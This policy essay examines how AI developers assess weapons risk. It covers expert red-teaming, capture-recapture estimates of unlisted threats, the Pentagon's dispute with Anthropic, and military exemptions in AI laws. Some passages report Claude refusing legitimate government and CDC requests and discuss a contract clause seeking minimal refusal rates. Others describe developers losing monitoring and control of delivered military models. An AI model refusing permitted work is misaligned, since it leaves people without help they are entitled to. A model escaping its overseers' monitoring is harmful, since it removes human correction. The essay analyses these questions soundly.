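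Open-ended red-teaming asks people to look for dangerous ideas directly. Anthropic had a group of its STEM fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm, and reviewers found the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Since the model tends to extend whatever framing a user supplies, this method mostly explores ideas close to those the red-teamers already have, so biologists will mostly find biological weapons. Experts can also miss possibilities within their own field. A panel of the best nuclear physicists in 1933 would presumably have included Rutherford, who that year dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms.

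A developer can also study how people use a model after its release, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a way to find emerging risks. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Users have a much wider range of interests than any expert panel, so their conversations could contain a threat that no expert had suggested.

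The developer still has to recognise a new weapon from a user's questions, and Schrader would have asked about insecticides and Szilard about physics. This method also misses anyone who runs a downloaded model, and it gives a warning only after somebody has started work.

Forecasting is the only method that can cover a weapon without anyone having to describe it. A developer could ask forecasters how likely it is that some weapon outside a given list will kill 1,000 people within ten years. They might start from the historical rate. Since 1914, three kinds of weapon (poison gas, germ warfare and the atomic bomb) have each killed at least that many people for the first time in modern war, which is a rate of just under 3% a year over about 110 years.

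The rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Adding aerial bombing raises it to almost 4%, and treating germ warfare as ancient lowers it to under 2%. All of these rates come from a time when people did the research, so they may be too low if models speed it up. Forecasters did badly even on the Cambridge trial, a much more concrete question. They could learn from that result within months, but a forecast about an unknown weapon might take decades to check.

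### Estimating how many threats are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. A developer could apply this method, known as capture-recapture, to lists of threats. Suppose that two expert panels work separately. The first lists 20 threats and the second lists 25, with 10 in common. The second panel found half of the first panel's threats, so it presumably finds about half of all threats, and its own 25 imply a total of about 50:

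20 × 25 / 10 = 50

Together the panels listed 35 different threats, which leaves about 15 that neither mentioned. The result is very sensitive to the overlap:

| Threats in common | Estimated total | Listed by at least one panel | Unlisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 15 | 33 | 30 | 3 |

The calculation assumes that the panels think independently and that every threat is equally easy to think of. Neither is likely, because experts read the same papers and some threats are famous. The lists will therefore overlap too much, and the estimate of how many threats are missing will be too low. Recruiting the panels from different fields and countries would help.

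No amount of recruiting can account for threats that nobody could conceive. Such threats add nothing to the counts of 20, 25 or 10, so the estimate stays at 50 however many there are. Two panels of physicists working independently in 1930 would both have missed the neutron chain reaction, because James Chadwick did not discover the neutron until 1932.

The method still requires few resources, and it could show that a developer's list omits many threats that people can already imagine. None of the developers seems to have published such an estimate.

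### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a general reason to worry about inventions that nobody can yet name. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need fissile material, which is hard to get, but when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, nobody could have known that a much more accessible material wouldn't work.

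His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People will keep inventing things, and they can't reliably take an invention back.
2. At least one possible invention would let a small group devastate civilisation, or give states or ordinary people strong incentives to act in ways that do.
3. If invention continues, somebody will eventually find it.
4. The world has no reliable way to stop everyone who would then cause the devastation.

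Devastation is therefore extremely likely at some point, unless prevention becomes far more effective. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade.

The third premise depends on the number of inventions. If each major invention had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one would be about 10% after 100 inventions and 63% after 1,000. AI that sped up research tenfold would compress a century of inventions into a decade and leave less time to prepare, though the risk per invention would stay the same.

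The second premise is the weakest, because nobody has shown that the urn contains a black ball, and the possibility of one is not evidence that it exists. If the urn contains none, the number of draws doesn't matter. The lack of a catastrophe so far is only modest evidence that there is no black ball, since drawing one might have left nobody alive to discuss it.

Critics can also object that an invention such as a new vaccine or sensor can make an earlier or later discovery much less dangerous, so the order of inventions matters as well as their number. Bostrom has long argued for developing protective technologies first. That approach helps against pathogens, but it works less well if the attack is much cheaper than the defence, or if nobody knows what to defend against.

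The most common objection is that preventing every small group from using an easy weapon of mass destruction might require constant surveillance of everyone, and a state with that power could itself become a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not claim that his hypothesis alone justifies such surveillance. The objection is a good reason not to build a surveillance state because of an unproven hypothesis, but it doesn't make the hypothesis less likely to be true.

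The argument favours precautions that developers can take without being able to describe the weapon. For example, they can protect a model's weights from theft, or release a much more capable model to a small group first, so that surprises appear while developers can still withdraw the model.

### The chance of missing something

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers act as if their lists of dangerous capabilities were complete. They reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found none with a process for estimating the chance that the developer had failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability. They compare managing these risks to crossing a minefield. Most frameworks aim to avoid the mines that developers can detect, and some developers are researching better detection, but the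 frameworks contain almost nothing about mines that nobody can detect yet.

Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's March 2025 policy as one example. In it, the company promised a "compelling case" that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk, but left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand such AI well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason to give a wide estimate of the risk, not to omit it.

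The missing number matters because it determines how reassuring a clean test is. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some dangerous ability, and that its tests never raise a false alarm. After the tests find nothing, the remaining chance is

0.1 × *m* / (0.1 × *m* + 0.9)

where *m* is the chance that the tests miss the ability when it is there. If *m* is 10%, the remaining risk is about 1%. If *m* is 80%, it is about 8%, so the tests have hardly changed anything. A developer that reports only the clean result leaves readers unable to tell these cases apart.

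Collman and colleagues argue that publishing a guess for *m* is better than publishing nothing, because others can then criticise it. Developers could object that any figure would be invented and would look more precise than it is. Collman and colleagues still seem right, provided that the developer publishes a range and explains where it came from.

For known threats, a developer could estimate the miss rate, *m*, by counting the dangerous abilities in its older models that its tests missed and users later found. If the tests had missed three out of 20, *m* would be about 15%, or somewhat more if users had also overlooked some abilities. That estimate would not apply to weapons nobody has conceived, for which *m* is close to 100% because no test looks for them.

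Newer documents partly answer the criticism. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, but it does so in the chapter on misaligned AI rather than the one on weapons. On new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says it holds its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", but gives no probability that the judgement is wrong.

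## Defence contracts and the developer's conflict of interest

Anthropic itself decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the company's threshold for new weapons, and other developers also judge their own models. Several of these companies sell to the US military, which pays for models that are good at military work. This may give them a reason not to examine too closely how much their models help people fight.

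Some of the companies used to refuse this business. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to supply AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) dates OpenAI's award to June.)

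The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contract records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could give them test data for military uses and briefings on its missions and threats. In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed, comment on its AI strategy and run exercises to predict the risks of future models. They must therefore give the Pentagon a kind of risk assessment, but the published terms don't seem to require them to share it with anyone else.

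### Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

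On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the second treated as essential a company that the first treated as a danger to national security.

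Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on its classified networks.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
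| Who can be a risk under the law | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction; no further action reported | Anthropic's request for a rehearing apparently undecided |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the two judges in the Washington majority said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but that the statute they were applying depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply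 Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

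For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as binding despite the ruling in San Francisco. The Washington ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

### What the companies let military customers do

Anthropic had looser rules for the Pentagon than for the public even before the dispute. It supplied Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security work, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. The table is based mainly on facts that neither side disputed in the San Francisco case.

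| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | The system records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them or intervene |
| Usage policy | General rules, including a ban on weapons work | Fewer limits; allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence |
| Uses always forbidden | A long list | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
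| Enforcement | Anthropic can close accounts | By contract only, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts |

The Pentagon describes the rules as much stricter. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". He may have meant the commercial terms, which would presumably apply to a defence contractor that buys ordinary Claude. If so, his statement would be consistent with the court's account of the negotiations. But Michael negotiated for the Pentagon, so he is not a neutral source.

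OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound at least as strict as the two the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic, so the difference may be in the wording. Announcing the deal, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it reflected a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). That principle would not necessarily forbid a weapon that chooses its own targets, because a commander can be responsible for such a weapon. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

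In a March update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that new wording would also forbid using personal data bought from commercial sellers to surveil Americans. It added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement. But The Intercept (2026) complained that month that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. Without the full text, outsiders cannot check how the limits fit together.

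Even less is known about Google and xAI. The Intercept found a "System Oversight" section, its text fully redacted, in OpenAI's February amendment, but no such section in the records for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that they lack one, because the government had not yet released both companies' agreements for classified networks.

### The clause on refusals

One version of OpenAI's contract describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept reported the phrase in September 2026, citing records it had obtained. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to it.

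The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number that day. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that confirmation, and days afterwards said that the document was not the final version.

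OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon says the wording is not in any active contract with OpenAI. Neither gave The Intercept the final text. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government blacked out the whole section. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate dispute.

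OpenAI's own account establishes that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but it is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. A government office could easily have released the wrong draft, but the signed document of 6 February is a good reason to doubt that this happened. Publishing the final section would settle what OpenAI agreed to, but not how often the model refuses in practice.

A low refusal rate can have an innocent purpose, since an analyst who has to read a terrorist's messages needs a model that will summarise them. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary on the appeals court's ruling, Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

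The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from refusals that protect people. Suppose an analyst makes 1,000 requests, five of which the model should refuse. If the model refuses 0.5% of the requests, it might be refusing exactly those five, or it might be refusing five harmless requests and complying with all the dangerous ones.

### What a military contract adds

A conflict of interest arises when people rely on the judgement of a person or company with another interest, such as money, that could bias that judgement. The conflict exists even if the judgement is sound, so a conflict does not by itself show bias.

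Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who dismissed Anthropic's nuclear safeguards as theatre, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She also said their forecasts tend to stress risks that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race. The conflict of interest applies to every developer, including those without military contracts. A military contract could make it worse in several ways, some much better documented than others.

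### Uplift as a selling point

A developer that sells to hospitals gains nothing from a model that helps people make nerve gas. A developer that sells to the Pentagon has a customer paying for military advantage, and uplift in targeting or weapons research is a large part of what that customer hopes to buy. A test result showing such uplift could therefore help the developer sell the model, even though its risk report would have to treat the same result as evidence of danger.

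Bias doesn't require anyone to lie. Researchers who run an uplift study have to decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and what counts as success. Suppose that a model really makes people 1.6 times as likely to succeed, and that ten such decisions each lower the measured figure by 5%:

1.6 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

The study would find no benefit at all, although each decision might look defensible.

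Pentagon contracts give developers a motive to weaken or skip tests, but so far no public evidence shows that any developer has done so to please the Pentagon. The contracts probably also didn't cause the frameworks to omit conventional weapons, since OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework, which omits them, in April 2025, before it won its contract. The contracts could still give a developer a reason not to add conventional weapons to its framework.

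The direct financial motive is small. A $200 million contract is about 0.01% of Anthropic's valuation of nearly $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026. But the Pentagon can put much more than its own contract at risk. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation might lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite its financial interest in accepting them, which is decent evidence that money does not always decide what a developer does. But the refusal was about how the Pentagon could use Claude. A developer that never tests for targeting uplift avoids such a public dispute, so the refusal is weaker evidence that Anthropic would resist pressure over its assessments.

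The companies have to brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, so an auditor with access to those briefings could compare them with the published risk assessments. If a company described the same model as far more capable in the briefings, that would be evidence of this bias.

### The buyer as tester

Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, it and the cloud companies that host the model run their own evaluations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the testers use prompts that mimic real work and compare the answers with people's answers and with earlier baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

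This arrangement reduces the developer's influence, since Anthropic cannot choose the questions or grade the answers. But the buyer has its own interest in the outcome, because it mainly needs to know whether the model can do the work it is bought for. The wording it proposed to OpenAI suggests that it sees many refusals as defects. It has much less reason to ask how dangerous the same ability would be if others had it, or to publish the answer.

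The Pentagon's double role is well documented, but there is no evidence that it has biased the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the results are secret.

### A different model from the one assessed in public

The evidence that military and commercial versions differ is much stronger. Claude Gov has its own models, rules and monitoring. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for the CDC's mission.

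How much the difference matters depends on what a public assessment measured. The Cambridge biology trial used models without their safety classifiers, so results like these could still roughly indicate what a military version can do. Results about refusals or monitoring do not carry over, because these differ in the military version. Even a measurement of ability could be too low if the developer later trains the model on military problems. The section on OpenAI's mission models covers "refinement" as well as testing, so such training is at least plausible.

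The developer also learns less about how its model is used after delivery. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. If Anthropic doesn't hear about failures, it can't use them to correct its risk assessment.

The two courts described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Judge Lin found that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic can train restrictions into a model, and that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic loses control of the model on delivery. Assessment before delivery therefore matters more for a military model than for a commercial one, which the developer can still monitor, restrict or withdraw.

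### Access that depends on goodwill

The government can withdraw the clearances and cooperation that classified testing requires. Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting. After President Trump's order in February 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

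It is unclear from the court's account whether those orders covered the nuclear red-teaming, but the same agency ran it. A dispute over military contracts can therefore at least threaten safety work in another department. There is no evidence that any developer has softened a finding to protect its access, but the threat described in Henderson's dissent could tempt one to do so.

A contract can also put a company's staff inside the military. Under the February amendment, OpenAI engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. They would see how the models fail in practice, which would help an assessment, but they would also depend on the customer for their posts. Nobody seems to have studied how that dependence affects their judgement.

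Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, thinks the contracts are a reason to doubt the companies' stated limits, because they agreed to refine models for "autonomous systems". That phrase could cover an unarmed supply drone, so it is weak evidence that any of them agreed to build autonomous weapons. Her point that the engineers work closely with the Pentagon is better supported.

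The government also depends on the developers. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had started using it. A developer whose model the government badly wants can probably withstand a disagreement, but a developer with a weaker model might find it much harder to report an unwelcome result.

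### What the contracts contribute

The best argument for the contracts is that nobody can assess military uses well without military knowledge. Biologists at Anthropic can't say how much Claude would help a targeting cell, but the Pentagon can supply realistic data and people who know the work.

A developer can also get government help with testing without selling to the military. The National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude more than a year before Anthropic won its Pentagon contract. An agency could test other military uses under a similar agreement, separate from any sales contract. The government could cancel that agreement too, but the developer would not risk its sales each time it reported a result.

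Defenders of the contracts also point out that lawful use by a state is not misuse. The America First Policy Institute, which took the government's side, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Michael gave an example in a sworn declaration, saying Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it would be a serious problem during an operation.

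Khlaaf also objects to corporate control, but from the opposite political side. She told The Intercept that companies should not make wartime decisions that are ultimately the obligations of states. But a developer can measure uplift without controlling anyone's use of the model. It could permit every lawful use and still measure how much faster its model makes targeting, so neither objection is a reason not to measure uplift.

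Military testers know the operations and can use secret data, so they are probably better than the developer at judging whether a model suits a particular task. This is the remaining argument that the developer's tests are unnecessary, but the Pentagon's case against Anthropic depended on the fear that the military's own tests might not be enough. The appeals court accepted that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". The department would have had much less reason to worry if testing could reliably predict how Claude would behave.

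Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon did not explain in its records why testing before deployment would miss such problems. The Pentagon may still be right, because tests can easily miss a rare failure. But since it has questioned its own tests in court, it has a weak case for using them in place of the developer's.

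## Military and national-security exemptions in AI law

Lawmakers could order the assessments that neither a developer nor its military customer has much reason to make. So far, the laws on frontier models require very little assessment of military use or conventional weapons. They limit what a developer must assess with three legal devices:

- Excluding a use. The law does not apply to AI that serves a military purpose, whoever supplies it.
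- Excluding an actor. The law does not apply to a government, or to what a government does.
- Defining the covered harm narrowly. The law applies to the developer and the model, but only to certain weapons or outcomes.

A private company's model might help an army plan missile strikes. A law that excludes military use would exempt both the company and the army, while one that excludes governments would exempt only the army. Even without a military exemption, a law that covers only harm from CBRN weapons would not require anyone to assess the model's help with missiles.

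### The European Union excludes a use

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of entity, including arms companies as well as armies. The Act also excludes systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU if people there use their output only for those purposes.

The word "exclusively" matters because most frontier models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Recital 24, one of the Act's explanatory notes, covers three cases. If a company sells a system for both defence and civilian purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's use remains exempt. If an army uses a civilian system for defence, with or without changes, that use is also exempt. If the police start using a system built for the army, the Act applies, and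 the police must make sure the system complies.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model and assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. One of the four risks it requires them to assess is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, which covers help that makes an attack easier for malicious actors or more destructive.

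Explosives and armed drones can be covered by the Code's risk assessment only under the duty to look for other systemic risks. This duty requires signatories to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's list of relevant capabilities also includes acquiring or spreading weapons, without limiting this to CBRN weapons.

A bombing affects public security, but a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. A signatory could argue that a few extra bombings do not meet this test. A regulator could reply that a model built into thousands of products provides the same dangerous help through all of them. The military exclusion does not affect this dispute, because a terrorist is not using the model for defence.

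### California, New York and Illinois narrow the harm

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for "catastrophic risk". The law's definition of that term (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) determines which weapons the framework must cover.

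The risk must be foreseeable and material. The model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. It must also do at least one of these things:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
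- evade the control of its developer or user.

An incident has to meet both the threshold and the list. The table applies them to five invented incidents.

| What the model does | Result | Meets the threshold? | On the list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives expert help with a truck bomb | 168 deaths | Yes | No |
| Gives expert help with a dirty bomb | No deaths, $2 billion in lost property | Yes | Yes |
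| Attacks a crowd with armed drones, unsupervised | 60 deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Writes software for drones whose pilots choose the targets | 60 deaths | Yes | No |
| Gives expert help with 20 separate nerve gas attacks | 5 deaths in each | No | Yes |

Only the dirty bomb and the unsupervised drones qualify. The truck bomb kills as many people as the one in Oklahoma City, but explosives are not on the list. The nerve gas attacks kill 100 people in total, but no single incident is large enough.

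SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion resembles the argument that bomb instructions are already public, and neither should extend to troubleshooting.

The last important exclusion is for risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which legislators added by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It applies only when the government acts lawfully, so it does not cover every risk from a military model. If someone stole the Pentagon's version of a model and used it to make nerve gas for an attack, neither the theft nor the attack would be lawful federal activity, so the developer would still have to assess that risk.

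Repealing the federal exclusion would do little to bring conventional weapons into SB 53. A model could propose a target, an officer could approve it, and the strike could kill 156 people at a school. Even if the strike was unlawful, and therefore outside the exclusion, SB 53 would not cover it, because the model would not have helped with a CBRN weapon, acted without oversight or escaped anyone's control. The exclusion matters mainly for unsupervised weapons and cyberattacks. The law's narrow definition of harm already leaves out targeting support and explosives.

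Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the definition for covering only specific types of risk and only harm above a high threshold. New York and Illinois nevertheless adopted nearly the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois' version "virtually identical" to the other two. New York's original RAISE Act instead used a "critical harm" test, which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), roughly halved the casualty threshold. CBRN weapons are the only weapons named in either version.

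The laws differ more in how they treat governments and how they check compliance. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
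| Can a government agency be a "frontier developer"? | Unclear, because the act doesn't define "person" | No | No |
| Strict conflict with a federal contract | The contract prevails | No such clause apparent | No such clause |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Illinois act, auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay cannot depend on the result. This addresses part of the conflict of interest in companies assessing their own models. But the auditors check whether the developer complied with the act, and a developer can comply without testing whether its models can help with explosives or targeting.

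### The Council of Europe excludes defence entirely

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Article 3 does not require a state to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the state's democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention's scope altogether because the Council's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from its work.

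Removing the defence exclusion would not create a duty to measure uplift. For example, a state could study whether an army's model discriminates against an ethnic group without learning how much faster the model lets the army find targets.

### One model, sold to the public and adapted for a defence ministry

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it to the public. Someone then trains a copy on military data, removes most of its refusals and sets it up to help a defence ministry plan strikes. It matters a great deal whether the developer or the ministry makes these changes.

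| Law | Public version | Version adapted by the developer | Version adapted by the ministry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developer assesses systemic risks | Probably nobody has to assess it | Probably nobody has to assess it |
| California | Developer assesses catastrophic risks | Developer, unless a federal contract strictly conflicts | Probably nobody |
| New York | Developer assesses catastrophic risks | Developer | Nobody |
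| Illinois | Developer; from 2028, an auditor checks compliance | Same as the public version | Nobody |
| Council of Europe | Each party decides how to have risks to rights assessed | Nobody | Nobody |

In the EU, the version adapted for military use seems to fit the military exclusion. However, Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems, while the duty to assess systemic risk applies to models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* shows that the Act distinguishes between the two. The European Commission's guidelines also treat a developer's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a strict reader could argue that the developer must still assess the military version.

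A ministry would answer that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, whoever carries out the work, and that assessing the model would mean assessing the military system built on it. That reading is more likely to prevail, though no court seems to have considered the question. If the ministry adapts the model itself, only the military purpose exempts it, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

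The American laws are stricter about military versions. All three require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Supplying the model to a third party for use counts as deployment, and none of the laws makes an exception for military customers. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. For the strike-planning model, those assessments would cover theft of the model and its help with CBRN weapons, but not its help with ordinary strikes.

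The developer can redact its disclosures as national security requires, though it must normally describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It also does not have to report if it supplies the model mainly for development or evaluation, which might cover some of the prototypes in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. In California, the Pentagon could also sign a contract that forbids the disclosure, since the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

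If the customer is the French defence ministry, neither the federal exclusion nor the federal contract clause applies. A Californian developer could therefore have to disclose more publicly about a model it adapts for an ally than about one it adapts for the Pentagon. But the difference is small for strike planning, because the definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it for either customer as long as people supervise the strikes.

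The American laws barely apply when the ministry makes the changes. New York and Illinois define a "person" as a private individual or organisation, so a ministry cannot be a frontier developer. A ministry could buy the public version, remove its refusals and train it for war, and none of these laws would require a new assessment. The developer's assessment of the public version would predate the changes that matter most.

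### Reasons for the exemptions

Lawmakers have three main reasons for exempting the military from AI laws, and the most basic is that they often lack the power to include it. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. The US Constitution severely limits a state's power to regulate the federal government, so California could do little to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI.

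This is a good reason for California not to regulate the Pentagon, but it does not show that nobody should. It is also a weaker reason not to impose a duty on the private developer, which California already regulates. *The AI Act National Security Exception* raises the same point as a legal objection in the EU, arguing that the exception contradicts earlier rulings by the EU's own court. In 2020, for instance, the court held that EU law covered an order for telecom companies to send data to British intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security.

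A similar ruling on the AI Act could bring the developer's adaptation of the model back under the law. It would matter less for armed forces' own activities, where the case that EU law does not apply is stronger. Negotiators settled the exception only in the final stages of their talks, according to the version of the article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum.

The same article points out that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. An intelligence agency and the police might use the same model to track suspected terrorists. Under recital 24, the AI Act covers the police use, but an outsider may find it difficult to discover which use is taking place.

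ECNL (2022), a European nonprofit that works on civil society law, objected that an early draft did not make clear whether the exception covered a company that built a military system on its own initiative and then tried to sell it to governments. The final text exempts such a company, provided that it sells the system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The second reason is secrecy, since a public report on what a strike-planning model can do would help an enemy prepare for it. But that is a reason to keep the results secret rather than to skip the assessment. The state laws already permit redactions, and Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. A similar arrangement for a military model would need auditors with security clearances, which governments already grant to people who work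 for private companies.

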